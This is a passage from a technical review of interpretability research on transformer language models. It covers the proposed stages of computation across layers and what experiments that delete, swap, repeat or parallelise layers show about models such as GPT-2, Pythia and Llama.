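Lad and colleagues then used the logit lens to check whether the model had turned these features into a prediction. Besides KL divergence, they measured entropy, the uncertainty of the prediction at each layer. If the logit lens gives token $w$ the probability $q(w)$, the entropy in bits is

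$$H = -\sum_w q(w) \log_2 q(w)$$

Entropy ranges from 0, when a prediction puts all its probability on one token, to 15.6 bits, when it spreads its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary. Entropy stayed high through the early and middle layers and began to fall steadily around the midpoint, along with the KL divergence from the final prediction.

One sentence in the revised paper describes the KL divergence as low in the early and middle layers. This must be a mistake, because a low value there would mean the prediction had almost settled, and the paper later describes the divergence as declining from around the middle.

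The case for separating feature engineering from prediction depends heavily on the logit lens. Lombardo and colleagues used a corrected lens to show that the logit lens can miss information in early and middle layers, so some of the progress toward a prediction that seems to begin at the midpoint may have begun earlier.

### Neurons that raise or lower scores

The third stage turns the features into candidate next tokens, and the main evidence for how it does so comes from the MLPs. A neuron in an MLP writes a fixed vector, $w_{\text{out}}$, multiplied by its activation. Applying the output map gives

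$$v = W_U\, w_{\text{out}}$$

This list has one number for each token in the vocabulary, showing how much the neuron raises or lowers that token's score when its activation is positive. For most neurons, the numbers form a bell-shaped distribution. Prediction and suppression neurons have extreme values for a small set of tokens.

Two statistics identify them. If $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $V$ numbers in $v$, then

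$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t \left(\frac{v_t-\mu}{s}\right)^3 \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t \left(\frac{v_t-\mu}{s}\right)^4$$

High kurtosis means that a few values lie far from the rest. Skew is positive if those values are mostly above the rest and negative if they are mostly below. Prediction and suppression neurons both have high kurtosis, but prediction neurons have positive skew and suppression neurons have negative skew. Suppose a neuron raises the scores of one token in a thousand by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged. Its skew is about 32 and its kurtosis about 1,000, compared with 0 and 3 for a bell curve. If the neuron lowered those scores instead, the kurtosis would be the same and the skew would be about −32.

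In all 16 models, prediction neurons begin to appear around the middle layers. Their share of each layer's neurons peaks at about 85% of the model's depth, around layer 9 in GPT-2 small and layer 40 in GPT-2 XL. It then falls over the last 10% or so, where suppression neurons become more common. The logit-lens prediction approaches the model's final prediction fastest in the layers where the share of prediction neurons is rising.

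Among the Phi models, Phi-1 has fewer prediction neurons than its successors, and its predictions approach the final output more slowly. In the best-performing Phi models, prediction neurons make up nearly 15% of a layer and suppression neurons 25%, five to eight times the shares in GPT-2. But these models also differ in training, so the comparison cannot show that more prediction neurons make the prediction settle faster. Testing that would require removing the neurons and repeating the measurement.

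One weakness of the criterion is that kurtosis depends on vocabulary size. In the one-in-a-thousand example, kurtosis is close to the size of the vocabulary divided by the number of affected tokens. A neuron that raises the same 50 tokens would have about three times the kurtosis in Qwen2.5 as in GPT-2, because Qwen2.5's vocabulary is about three times as large. A single cut-off would therefore count more neurons in Qwen2.5. This does not affect the comparison between Phi and GPT-2, whose vocabularies are about the same size.

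The other weakness is that the labels ignore the neuron's activation. In Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, an activation is the product of two quantities, either of which can be negative. When the product is negative, a neuron classed as a prediction neuron lowers the scores of its tokens instead of raising them. Counting neurons by their output weights therefore does not show how many raise or lower scores on a given text.

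### The "-ing" test

"Ensembling" implies that many weak signals combine into a better prediction. Lad and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 XL by training linear probes to predict whether the last token of a 24-token text ends in "-ing". The probes used the activations, at the second-to-last token, of 32 prediction and suppression neurons whose weights promote or suppress such tokens. Half of the texts ended in "-ing", so guessing would score 50%.

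The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which did about as well as the model's own predictions. Probes that combined several prediction neurons did better than any single neuron and sometimes better than the model.

This shows that the neurons hold different pieces of information about the next token, but not that the model combines them as the classifier does. A classifier with more inputs will usually do better unless the inputs are redundant, so a group of ordinary neurons from the same layers might also beat its best member. Comparing the two groups would show whether prediction neurons are special. The classifier's advantage over the model also means less than it seems to, because the classifier was trained on this one question, whereas the model has to choose among all tokens.

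If the stage works like an ensemble, the contributions of different layers should mostly add up. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent layers counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream in five of seven major open models. In such a model, counting the prediction neurons in each layer would overstate their net effect.

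### Sharpening or calibration?

The last stage starts where suppression neurons become dominant. Lad and colleagues suggest that these neurons remove features the model no longer needs, lower the scores of unlikely tokens and adjust its confidence. They also found that the MLPs' outputs grow with depth and are largest in the final layers of all 16 models. The residual stream tends to grow too, and normalization divides by its size, so a larger output does not necessarily have a larger effect.

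To test for sharpening directly, the researchers ran some layers twice. They took a block of five consecutive layers and ran each one a second time before moving on. With a block of three, for example, the order would be

$$\ldots,\ 4,\ 5,\ 5,\ 6,\ 6,\ 7,\ 7,\ 8,\ \ldots$$

Repeating a block in the second half of the model consistently lowered the entropy of the final prediction relative to the original model. Repeating earlier layers lowered it less.

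Lower entropy means a more confident prediction, but not necessarily a better one. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the entropy is 0.53 bits. Doubling the gap to 4 reduces it to 0.13 bits, whether or not the leading token is right. Any layer that widens the gap in favour of the leading token could therefore lower entropy when it runs twice.

The result also doesn't separate sharpening from prediction ensembling, because it appears throughout the second half of the model. A block of five layers makes up 42% of the layers in GPT-2 small but 10% of those in GPT-2 XL, so in the smaller model almost any late block includes layers from both proposed stages.

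Benchmark results are more informative than entropy. Lad and colleagues report that repeating layers at about 80–90% of depth also improved performance. Their example is Qwen2.5 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a short passage. Greater confidence alone should rarely change which ending ranks first, so if the improvement holds up, the repeated layers must also make the ranking more accurate.

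The name "sharpening" doesn't fit everything that happens in the final stage. Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small lowers the score of a token that already scores highly, which usually makes the prediction less certain. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2025) renamed the stage "residual calibration" in the NeurIPS version of *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They also describe the whole proposal there as a hypothesis, whereas in the June version they called it a framework.

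A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. The new name therefore covers both rises and falls in confidence, but it also requires a different test, because entropy can't distinguish justified confidence from overconfidence. *Calibration Across Layers* (2025) examined confidence and predictions through the depth of four models, including Phi-2 and Llama 3, mainly on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. It concludes that calibration is not restricted to the final stages. Calibration alone therefore doesn't distinguish the last layers, although they may still do more of it than the others.

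### Which heads belong to which stage?

Of the table's links between head types and stages, only the one between subjoiner heads and detokenization comes from the stage study's own measurements. The others compare head positions from earlier circuit studies with the proposed work of each stage.

| Head type | Example positions (relative depth) | Closest stage | Basis for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
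| Subjoiner | Pythia 2.8B: 0.06 | Detokenization | Measured attention within long words |
| Previous-token | GPT-2 small: 0.18–0.55; strongest in OLMo 1B: 0.73 | Detokenization | Inferred from function |
| Induction | GPT-2 small: 0.45–1.00; Pythia 1B: 0.27–0.47 | No good match | Function and depth disagree |
| Function-vector | Slightly deeper than induction heads in most models | Feature engineering | Inferred from function and depth |
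| Mover | GPT-2 small: 0.82–0.91; GPT-2 medium: 0.61–0.83 | Prediction ensembling | Inferred from function and depth |
| Suppression | GPT-2 small: 0.91–1.00; GPT-2 medium: 0.83 | Residual sharpening | Inferred from function and depth |

Lad and colleagues argue that detokenization needs heads that copy from nearby earlier tokens, as previous-token heads do. But the same copied information also serves induction, which has nothing to do with joining tokens into words. Some previous-token heads also sit too deep to fit the proposed stages. The last ones in GPT-2 small are at relative depth 0.55, by which point prediction ensembling should already have started.

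Induction heads fit the stages even less well. They raise the score of a particular next token, which is what prediction ensembling is supposed to do. But in Pythia 1B they are all before the midpoint, where the model is supposed to be building features. When a random sequence repeats, the model can predict the next token by copying, without using word meanings. If induction heads determine the prediction, the KL divergence between the intermediate layers' predictions and the final output should fall at an earlier layer on repeated random text than on ordinary text. Measuring this would show how much the stages depend on the kind of text.

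Mover heads fit better, since they write candidate answers and mostly sit in the second half of the GPT-2 models. In GPT-2 small, the main ones are close to the peak in prediction neurons. That closeness may be partly a coincidence, because most movers in GPT-2 medium come well before the peak.

Suppression heads and suppression neurons differ in which tokens they suppress. A suppression head lowers the score of a token it attends to in the context, so it can act on almost any word, while a suppression neuron's output weights always target the same small set of tokens. Both appear near the end of GPT-2 small, which is consistent with a shared role but does not show that they work together.

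### How sharp are the boundaries?

Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the stage boundaries are approximate and several stages may occur in the same layer. They place the change from features to predictions near the model's midpoint, and they find that suppression neurons take over in roughly the last tenth. They give no comparable figure for the end of detokenization. Local attention declines gradually, so any boundary there is a matter of choice.

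Averaging over tokens makes it harder to tell whether the changes are sudden or gradual. Suppose that in a 48-layer model, the entropy of each token's prediction falls from 12 bits to 2 in a single layer, which is equally likely to be any of the last 24. The average entropy then falls smoothly over those 24 layers, by about 0.4 bits per layer, although each individual prediction changed suddenly. Lad and colleagues note that individual tokens may follow different paths from the average.

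The averages could also create an order that individual tokens do not share. A model might settle on "York" after "New" in layer 5 but not resolve the sense of an ambiguous word until layer 20. If easy predictions tend to settle early and hard ones late, the average over a million tokens could still show features before predictions. To test whether each token passes through the stages in turn, researchers would have to make all the measurements on the same tokens and compare the layer where a word's sense becomes readable with the layer where the prediction that depends on it settles.

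## What happens when a layer is deleted?

A language model usually still predicts most tokens as before when one of its middle layers is deleted, but not when its first layer is deleted. Lad and colleagues started from this contrast when they proposed their four stages. Newer experiments complicate the contrast, because a model that still passes multiple-choice tests after a deletion may no longer be able to do simple sums.

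### One layer at a time

Lad and colleagues deleted each layer in turn, without retraining, from four GPT-2 models with 12 to 48 layers and four Pythia models with 24 or 32. They ran each altered model on one million tokens of the Pile and recorded the KL divergence from the original model, the share of tokens on which both models had the same top prediction, and the change in entropy.

Deleting layer 0 ruined the model's predictions, spreading probability over a great many tokens rather than concentrating it on one wrong token. Lad and colleagues explain that the rest of the network then lacks information about the immediate context and receives input unlike anything it had in training. The unfamiliar input is probably the larger problem, because heads in layer 1 and later can still attend to nearby tokens, but they now receive raw token vectors, which normally only layer 0 has to process.

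Deleting the last layer also broke the models, while deleting a layer in between did little damage. GPT-2 tolerated these deletions better than Pythia. One possible reason is that OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so discourages it from relying on any one part. Another is that GPT-2's layers are smaller. Dividing total parameters by the number of layers gives about 31 million for GPT-2 XL and 58 million for Pythia 1.4B. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes from differences in architecture or in the number of layers.

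They also report that models with more layers are more robust. This is hard to interpret because one layer is 8% of a 12-layer model but only 2% of a 48-layer one. Each deletion would do less damage if the deeper model did the same work in smaller steps, or if it did that work in a few layers and had many spare ones. It would be fairer to compare deleting one layer from the 12-layer model with deleting four adjacent layers from the 48-layer model.

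### What the 72–95% covers

The best-known result from this work is that models keep 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy when a layer is deleted or adjacent layers are swapped. Lad and colleagues give this single range for both interventions in their abstract and do not specify which layers it covers. It cannot include deletion of the first layer, which ruins the predictions, and it almost certainly excludes deletion of the last, so it is best read as a range for layers away from the two ends. It is unclear whether the spread reflects differences between layers, between models or both.

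The measure is also slightly ambiguous. In the body of the paper, "relative accuracy" means how often the altered model agrees with the original, which is different from being right as often. Suppose the original is right on half of all tokens and the altered model agrees with it on 90%. If all the changed predictions were previously right, accuracy falls from 50% to 40%, which is only 80% of the original accuracy. If they were all previously wrong, accuracy cannot fall.

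High agreement per token can still mean low agreement over a passage. If disagreements were independent, two models that agreed on 95% of tokens would choose the same 20 tokens in a row only 36% of the time. At 72% agreement, they would do so about 0.1% of the time. This compounding matters much more when a model has to write out a calculation than when it only has to rank four given answers.

### From residual networks to pruned language models

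The idea behind these experiments is older than the language models. As Lad and colleagues recount, Veit, Wilber and Belongie argued in 2016 that residual networks, whose layers also add their outputs to a running vector, behave like ensembles of shallower networks. Write $g_\ell$ for everything layer $\ell$ adds. Two layers then give

$$h_2 = h_0 + g_0(h_0) + g_1\big(h_0 + g_0(h_0)\big)$$

If $g_1$ were linear, the last term would split into $g_1(h_0) + g_1(g_0(h_0))$, and the input would have four routes to the output: through neither layer, through either one alone, or through both. With $L$ layers there are $2^L$ routes, and deleting one layer removes half of them and leaves the rest unchanged. Real layers are not linear, so the routes interact, but the linear case explains why a model can still work after a layer is deleted.

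In 2024, researchers began to delete many layers at once to make language models cheaper to run. Men and colleagues' *ShortGPT* introduced a score called Block Influence. According to *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), the method removes the layers whose output vectors point in nearly the same direction as their inputs. Gromov and colleagues (2024) removed up to half of a model's layers with little effect on MMLU, but Csordás and colleagues report that mathematical ability was lost.

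Similarity between a layer's input and output is a weak guide to what the layer does. Csordás and colleagues found that the residual stream nearly always points in almost the same direction before and after a layer of Llama 3.1 70B, because its vectors all lie in a narrow range of directions. Block Influence, which scores layers by this similarity, therefore ranks them by small differences, and a later layer may depend on a small change in direction.

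### Which abilities survive

*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) deleted one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and tested the model on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test. Deleting early layers lowered accuracy by up to 0.3, while deleting middle or later ones made almost no difference and sometimes helped slightly.

Shrestha and colleagues deleted single layers from the instruction-tuned version of the same model, and from a Qwen2.5 and a Mistral model of similar size, then tested them on tasks that required written answers. The models still summarized news articles well, but deleting certain layers sharply lowered their scores on a programming test and on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The sensitive layers differed between the models. A few layers, including early ones in Qwen2.5 and some deeper ones in Llama, could be removed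 with almost no effect.

Deleting layers near the middle of Llama impairs the arithmetic itself, so the failures aren't only due to small errors piling up over a long answer, as in the 20-token calculation. Shrestha and colleagues tested this with 200 sums such as "(7 + 5) − 6", checking only the first token of each answer. Accuracy still fell substantially, even though deleting layers in this region had caused almost no loss on HellaSwag.

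Other deletions caused equally specific failures. Qwen2.5 left many more parentheses unbalanced in its code without layer 23 of 28. Mistral still answered correctly without layer 24, but then rambled. Both layers are well into the second half of the stack, at relative depths of 0.85 and 0.77.

Retraining after the deletions restores some abilities better than others. After losing a quarter of its layers and being retrained on the intact model's answers, Llama recovered about 90% of its original performance on classification tasks but only 63.4% on generative tasks. Shrestha and colleagues then made the conditions more favourable by retraining all the weights of pruned models on GSM8K's training problems.

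| Model | GSM8K, intact | Pruned, before retraining | Pruned, best after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | – | 11.3% |

Even far more training may not close the gap. Minitron, a Llama model that lost half its layers and then trained on about 94 billion tokens, scored 23.9% on GSM8K after further tuning, roughly half its baseline's score. Its makers chose the layers and the training data differently, so Shrestha and colleagues treat the comparison as only suggestive and do not claim that recovery is impossible. The results do rule out the interpretation of the early pruning work that the deleted layers had done nothing.

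### Late layers and later tokens

Csordás and colleagues asked what layers contribute to each other as well as to the output. Most of their experiments use Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten problems from GSM8K. They began with the size of each layer's addition relative to the stream it enters:

$$\frac{\lVert a_\ell + m_\ell \rVert}{\lVert h_\ell \rVert}$$

The ratio stays fairly steady through the first half, drops sharply near the middle, most steeply for attention, and rises again only in the last few layers. The stream grows as layers add to it, which would lower the ratio gradually but does not explain the sudden drop. The direction of the additions changes at the same point. Over much of the first half, layers tend to oppose and partly erase what the stream already contains, while after the middle they tend to reinforce it.

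To see which layers depend on which, the researchers skipped layer $s$ and measured how much the addition of each later layer $\ell$ changed. With bars for the altered run, the measure is

$$\frac{\lVert (h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell) - (\bar h_{\ell+1} - \bar h_\ell) \rVert}{\lVert h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell \rVert}$$

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model affected later layers much more than skipping one in the second half, but the model's prediction changed about as much in both cases. The late layers seem to adjust the same prediction largely independently of one another.

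Csordás and colleagues then skipped a layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on those tokens, except for a few layers near the very top. The architecture partly explains this, because a layer's output at one position can reach other positions only through attention heads in higher layers, and layer 60 of 80 has just 19 layers above it. But that number falls by only one per layer, so it cannot explain an abrupt change in the middle.

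The experiment also used text fixed in advance. When a model writes its own answer, a wrong token becomes part of the text and affects everything that follows. Deleting a late layer can therefore ruin a calculation even if that layer barely influences later tokens in this experiment, as the deletions in Qwen2.5 show.

Csordás and colleagues' finding that nearly every layer matters for the prediction and Lad and colleagues' finding that the middle layers are robust to deletion can both hold, because the studies summarize their measurements differently. Lad and colleagues averaged over a million tokens of ordinary text, whereas Csordás and colleagues took the largest change over their ten problems. Deleting a layer can leave 95% of top predictions unchanged even if the model needs that layer to predict an occasional digit.

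If late layers held extra steps for difficult questions, harder problems should make more use of them. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer index weighted by each layer's effect $e_\ell$ on later tokens:

$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}$$

The score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of steps in multi-step factual questions. Each level had only 20 examples, so a small shift could have gone undetected.

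The split into two halves also appears in the 8- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and more weakly in Qwen 3. The largest Qwen 3 model tested, with 32 billion parameters, differs from Llama in its first half. Its early layers mostly do not build on the contents of earlier tokens' streams, and integration across tokens starts only around layer 40 of 64. One layer appears to collect most of the information from the past at once. The late layers still have little effect on future predictions.

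### Computation that layers produce only together

Deleting one layer at a time cannot reveal how much of the work depends on several layers acting in sequence. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, isolate that part. For two layers $i$ and $j$, with $i$ the earlier, it is

$$U_{ij}(h) = g_j\big(h + g_i(h)\big) - g_j(h)$$

This is the difference that layer $i$'s output makes to what layer $j$ adds. It is zero if $j$ would have added the same vector without $i$. For a larger set $T$ of layers, let $F^S(h)$ be the stream after running only the layers in a subset $S$, in their usual order. The joint part is then

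$$U_T(h) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, F^S(h)$$

The alternating signs cancel everything a smaller group of the same layers could produce. Kim and Lim divide the length of $U_T$ by the length of what the last layer in the set actually adds. The result can exceed 1, so it is not a share of that layer's output.

They applied this to groups of two to six neighbouring layers in five Pythia models, OLMo 1B and Amber 7B, an open model with 32 layers. Joint computation grew during training in all seven. In Pythia 1.4B it rose from 0.35 to 0.58 for pairs, and from 0.02 to 1.23 for groups of six. It first rose clearly above its starting level there after about 2 billion tokens. The study's last Pythia checkpoint is from step 64,000 of 143,000, so the values may have changed later in training.

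To test whether the joint part matters, Kim and Lim subtracted it from the stream and let the rest of the model run. For a pair, this amounts to giving both layers the same input and adding their outputs. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length. They measured the damage using perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

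Removing the joint part did more damage than the random-vector control in all seven models and at all five group sizes. For groups of three in Pythia 6.9B, perplexity rose 809-fold, against twofold for the control. In Amber, the difference was as small as a 1.1-fold rise against 1.04-fold. These 35 comparisons are not independent, since the same models recur. The increases also vary erratically with group size, perhaps because a few groups with extreme damage dominate them.

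A random vector is a weak control, because most directions in a residual stream with thousands of dimensions carry little that later layers use. A stricter control would subtract a vector of the same norm taken from the last layer's ordinary output.

In Pythia 410M, the joint computation becomes concentrated in a band of fairly early layers, so the result for that model is consistent with the nearly independent late layers in Llama. Kim and Lim also studied only neighbouring layers, while Csordás and colleagues found that layers with a direct effect on each other can be far apart.

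Kim and Lim also removed blocks of layers. The table shows the least and most damaging of the four-layer blocks they report, with the resulting perplexity.

| Model | Layers | Intact | Least damaging block | Most damaging block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 34.7 | 12–15: 126.5 | 3–6: 23,694 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 22.0 | 10–13: 47.7 | 1–4: 1,783 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 19.3 | 26–29: 38.8 | 3–6: 8,146 |
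| OLMo 1B | 16 | 24.4 | 7–10: 173.8 | 1–4: 2,866 |
| Amber 7B | 32 | 11.0 | 7–10: 34.8 | 26–29: 49.9 |

None of these blocks seems to include layer 0, so in Pythia and OLMo the fragile region extends beyond the first layer. Amber is an exception, because removing layers 1 and 2 does less damage than removing layers 27 and 28.

Layers with weak joint computation can also be unsafe to remove, because a layer can matter through what it adds on its own. Of the neighbouring pairs in Pythia 1B, layers 1 and 2 have the least joint computation, yet removing them raises perplexity from 30.4 to 233.1. Removing layers 13 and 14, which have the most, raises it only to 90.6.

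### Self-repair

When a component is missing, later ones sometimes make up for it, which researchers call self-repair. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small do this for missing heads, and later layers can do it for a whole layer. Let $c_\ell$ be the amount that layer $\ell$ adds to the right token's score, and $\bar c_\ell$ the amount it adds after the deletion of layer $s$. Leaving normalization aside, the score falls by

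$$c_s - \sum_{\ell > s} (\bar c_\ell - c_\ell)$$

A layer's total effect, like a head's, can therefore be much smaller than its direct effect, so if deleting a layer causes little damage, that doesn't necessarily mean the layer did little.

This can happen without later layers responding in any special way. In several models, Patrawala and colleagues found layers that normally cancel part of what a neighbouring layer writes, so deleting the neighbour leaves less to cancel. The final normalization can also offset the loss, because it divides by the size of the stream, which may shrink when a layer is deleted. Suppose all layers together give the right token 10 units, which the model divides by 2 to get a score of 5. If deleting a layer removes one unit and shrinks the divisor to 1.8, the score is still 5.

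Deleting groups of layers together can reveal effects that separate deletions miss. In Pythia 1.4B, removing layers 1 and 2 multiplies perplexity by 8.3, and removing layers 3 and 4 multiplies it by 6.5. If the two effects added up in the model's loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, removing all four layers would multiply perplexity by about 54. In Kim and Lim's results, it rises about 300-fold, so keeping either pair prevents much of the damage caused by removing both.

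A large rise in perplexity can also overstate how much the deleted layers contribute. In Amber, removing layers 27 and 28 raises perplexity to 55.7, but removing layers 27 through 30 raises it to only 44.9. Some of the damage from the first deletion must therefore come from how layers 29 and 30 process unfamiliar input, rather than from losing the work of layers 27 and 28.

### What deletion can show about the stages

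Lad and colleagues found that deleting a layer at either end of a model does more damage than deleting one in the middle. This is consistent with a proposal that the first and last stages do something special, but it does not show what they do. Layer 0 would be just as indispensable if it only put the token vectors into a form that later layers can use, without joining any tokens into words.

The shift from feature engineering to prediction ensembling happens in the middle layers, where deleting any one layer has little effect. A model that shifted at 30% of its depth could have the same deletion curve as one that shifted at 70%. Lad and colleagues instead use the logit lens and prediction neurons to place the shift near the midpoint.

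Csordás and colleagues came closer to a test by skipping a layer for earlier tokens only and measuring the effect on later ones. Later tokens should benefit from features of the text that the layer computes, but mostly not from its adjustments to the current prediction. In Llama 3.1 70B, the effect on later tokens fades at about the depth where the logit-lens prediction starts to approach the final one. A change of stage near the midpoint would produce this result, but so would the model finishing gathering context there, whatever the later layers did.

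Deleting a whole layer gives even weaker evidence about head types, since it removes every head in the layer and the MLP. Averaging the results over ordinary text makes a head type's role harder still to detect. A layer that contains a model's only strong induction heads matters most where the text repeats itself. If that is one token in fifty, deleting the layer could spoil every one of those predictions and still leave 98% agreement with the original model.

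## What happens when layers are swapped or reordered?

Swapping two neighbouring layers keeps both layers' contributions but changes their order. In the middle of a model, this does less damage than deleting one of them. The model can still rely on circuits whose heads must run in a fixed order, because swapping neighbours reverses very few of the connections in such a circuit. Larger reorderings reverse many more connections and do more harm.

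### Swapping neighbours

Lad and colleagues swapped each pair of neighbouring layers in the four GPT-2 and four Pythia models from their deletion experiments, again without retraining. They compared each swap with a matching deletion, so the order 1-2-4-3-5 was compared with 1-2-4-5, which omits only layer 3. Swapping middle layers changed the model's output less than the matching deletion did. Accuracy on three benchmarks followed the same broad pattern as the output, with large losses for layers at the ends of the model and small losses for those in between.

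Swapping layers 0 and 1 ruined every model's predictions, much as deleting layer 0 did. This is probably because layer 1 receives raw token vectors in both cases. Swapping the last two layers was similarly damaging in some models, but the GPT-2 models kept most of their predictions.

Lad and colleagues suggest that some operations in the middle layers commute, meaning their order doesn't affect the result, but say this needs more experiments. They also compared each layer's output before and after a swap in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B. Most components' outputs pointed in similar directions after the move, but the attention heads in the second half of Pythia were more sensitive to it.

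In the layers that the stage proposal assigns to feature engineering, an MLP moved one place earlier produced output closer to the usual output of the MLP it displaced than to its own. The output of these MLPs must therefore depend heavily on what the residual stream already contains. The resemblance dropped sharply near the model's midpoint, which Lad and colleagues interpret as the boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling.

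Repeating or skipping blocks of layers put the boundaries elsewhere in a 36-layer model described in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026). Accuracy collapsed when a block extended across layer 6, and skipping became roughly harmless only after layer 25. These layers are at relative depths of 0.17 and 0.71, neither of them near the midpoint. The interventions differ too much for one result to refute the other, but boundaries that depend on the test are weak evidence for universal stages.

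### Why a swap does less damage than a deletion

Let $f$ be what the earlier of two neighbouring layers adds to the stream, and $g$ what the later one adds. The Jacobian $J_g$ is the matrix that converts a small change in the later layer's input into the resulting change in its output. To a first approximation, starting from a stream $h$, the three arrangements give

$$\text{normal order:}\quad h + f(h) + g\big(h+f(h)\big) \approx h + f + g + J_g f$$

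$$\text{swapped:}\quad h + g(h) + f\big(h+g(h)\big) \approx h + f + g + J_f g$$

$$f \text{ deleted:}\quad h + g(h) = h + g$$

The swap therefore changes the result by about $J_g f - J_f g$, and the deletion changes it by about $f + J_g f$. Both change how the layers influence each other, but the deletion also removes $f$ itself.

If $f(x) = 0.1x$, $g(x) = 0.1x^2$, and we start from $x = 1$, the first step gives 1.1 and the second adds $0.1 \times 1.1^2 = 0.121$.

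| Arrangement | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| $f$, then $g$ | 1.221 | 0 |
| $g$, then $f$ | 1.210 | 0.011 |
| Both read $x$, and their outputs are summed | 1.200 | 0.021 |
| $f$ deleted | 1.100 | 0.121 |

The deletion error is eleven times the swap error here because the two functions barely affect each other. Real layers interact more. In Pythia 1.4B, Kim and Lim found that an earlier layer's output changes what its neighbour adds by a vector 0.58 times as long as the addition. Suppose $f$ and $g$ have length 1, each alters the other's output by 0.58, and all these vectors are at right angles to one another. The swap error then has length $0.58\sqrt{2} \approx 0.82$ and the deletion error has length $\sqrt{1 + 0.58^2} \approx 1.16$, so deletion is still worse, but only by a factor of 1.4.

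The algebra may also explain why the ends of a model are fragile. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026), a single-author preprint, estimates the most each layer can magnify a small change to its input. In GPT-2 medium, the average value was 17.7 for layer 0, between 0.75 and 1.8 for layers 1 to 22, and 2.2 for the last layer. In Pythia 410M, it was 15.0 for layer 0, about 1 at layer 12, and 12.3 for the last layer. The difference between the two models' last layers fits Lad and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 tolerates a swap of its last two layers better than some other models. However, these figures are for the direction of change that each layer magnifies most, so the actual output of one layer may affect the next much less.

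Running two layers in parallel is a better test of their independence than swapping them, because layers can affect each other even when their order doesn't matter. Suppose one layer adds $f(x) = 0.1x$ to its input and the other adds $g(x) = 0.2x$. Either order turns 1 into 1.32, since the input is multiplied by 1.1 and 1.2 both ways, yet each layer adds more when it runs second. Giving both layers the same input and adding their outputs to it produces 1.30, and the difference from 1.32 reveals the interaction.

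### Reversing, shuffling and running layers in parallel

When more than two layers change places, the errors add up, to the same approximation, over every pair whose order changes:

$$\sum_{\substack{i<j \\ \text{order reversed}}} \big(J_j g_i - J_i g_j\big)$$

where $g_i$ is what layer $i$ adds. A block of 11 layers contains 55 pairs. Swapping two neighbours reverses one of them, a random order reverses half on average, and running the block backwards reverses all 55.

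Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) tested these larger changes in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, mainly on the 32-layer Llama 2 7B. They left the weights unchanged, kept some layers at each end in place, and altered a middle block that they widened step by step. They rescaled each task's score so that guessing gave 0 and the intact model gave 1. The table lists the changes from least to most harmful by median score across tasks.

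| Treatment of the middle block | What the layers do |
|---|---|
| Parallel, three passes | All read the same input; the model averages their outputs and feeds the average back in |
| Random order | Each runs once, in a shuffled sequence (average of ten shuffles) |
| Reverse order | Each runs once, last to first |
| Parallel, one pass | All read the same input; the model averages their outputs |
| Skipped | None of them runs |
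| Centre layer repeated | The middle layer's weights replace those of all the others |

Performance declined gradually under most changes to the layers, but repeating the centre layer soon reduced it to chance. The middle layers evidently do different work from one another, even though they tolerate much reordering. Random orders do less harm than reversal, as expected, because they reverse fewer pairs of layers. Sun and colleagues also suggest this.

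It is more surprising that a single parallel pass did worse than running the layers backwards. The averaging may explain it. If $M$ layers read the same stream $h$ and the model averages their outputs, the stream becomes

$$h + \frac{1}{M}\sum_i g_i(h)$$

so each layer contributes only a fraction $1/M$ of what it normally would. With the two functions in the worked example, averaging gives 1.1, which is as bad as deleting $f$.

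More passes through the block would make up the shortfall caused by averaging the layers' outputs. This would explain why three passes worked better than one, and why Sun and colleagues found that the best number of passes was roughly proportional to the number of layers in the block. Their own explanation is that some layers contribute only once they have other layers' output to use. Summing the outputs instead of averaging them would distinguish the two explanations, because it would remove the shortfall without adding passes.

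Smaller parallel groups do little harm. *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025) ran consecutive pairs of layers in parallel over a wide stretch of a model, and perplexity rose only slightly. Groups of three worked less well. Some extra damage was likely, since splitting 12 layers into groups of three cuts 12 of the connections between them, while splitting them into pairs cuts 6. The paper also found that shuffling consecutive layers was less risky than shuffling layers further apart.

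### Which tasks depend on order?

In Sun and colleagues' experiments, scores fell most steeply on GSM8K, which contains school-level math word problems, and ARC, which contains multiple-choice science questions. They fell less steeply on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which mostly test common sense. When layers were run in parallel, scores declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K.

One published example asks for the total cost of three sets of clothes, each with shorts at $16.50, trousers at $22.50 and shoes at $42. With about five middle layers in parallel, Llama 2 set up the right multiplications but calculated 42 × 3 as 142 and gave a total of $192.50. The intact model gave the correct total, $243. This is a single example, but Shrestha and colleagues saw something similar in a later Llama model, where deleting layers near the middle impaired the arithmetic itself.

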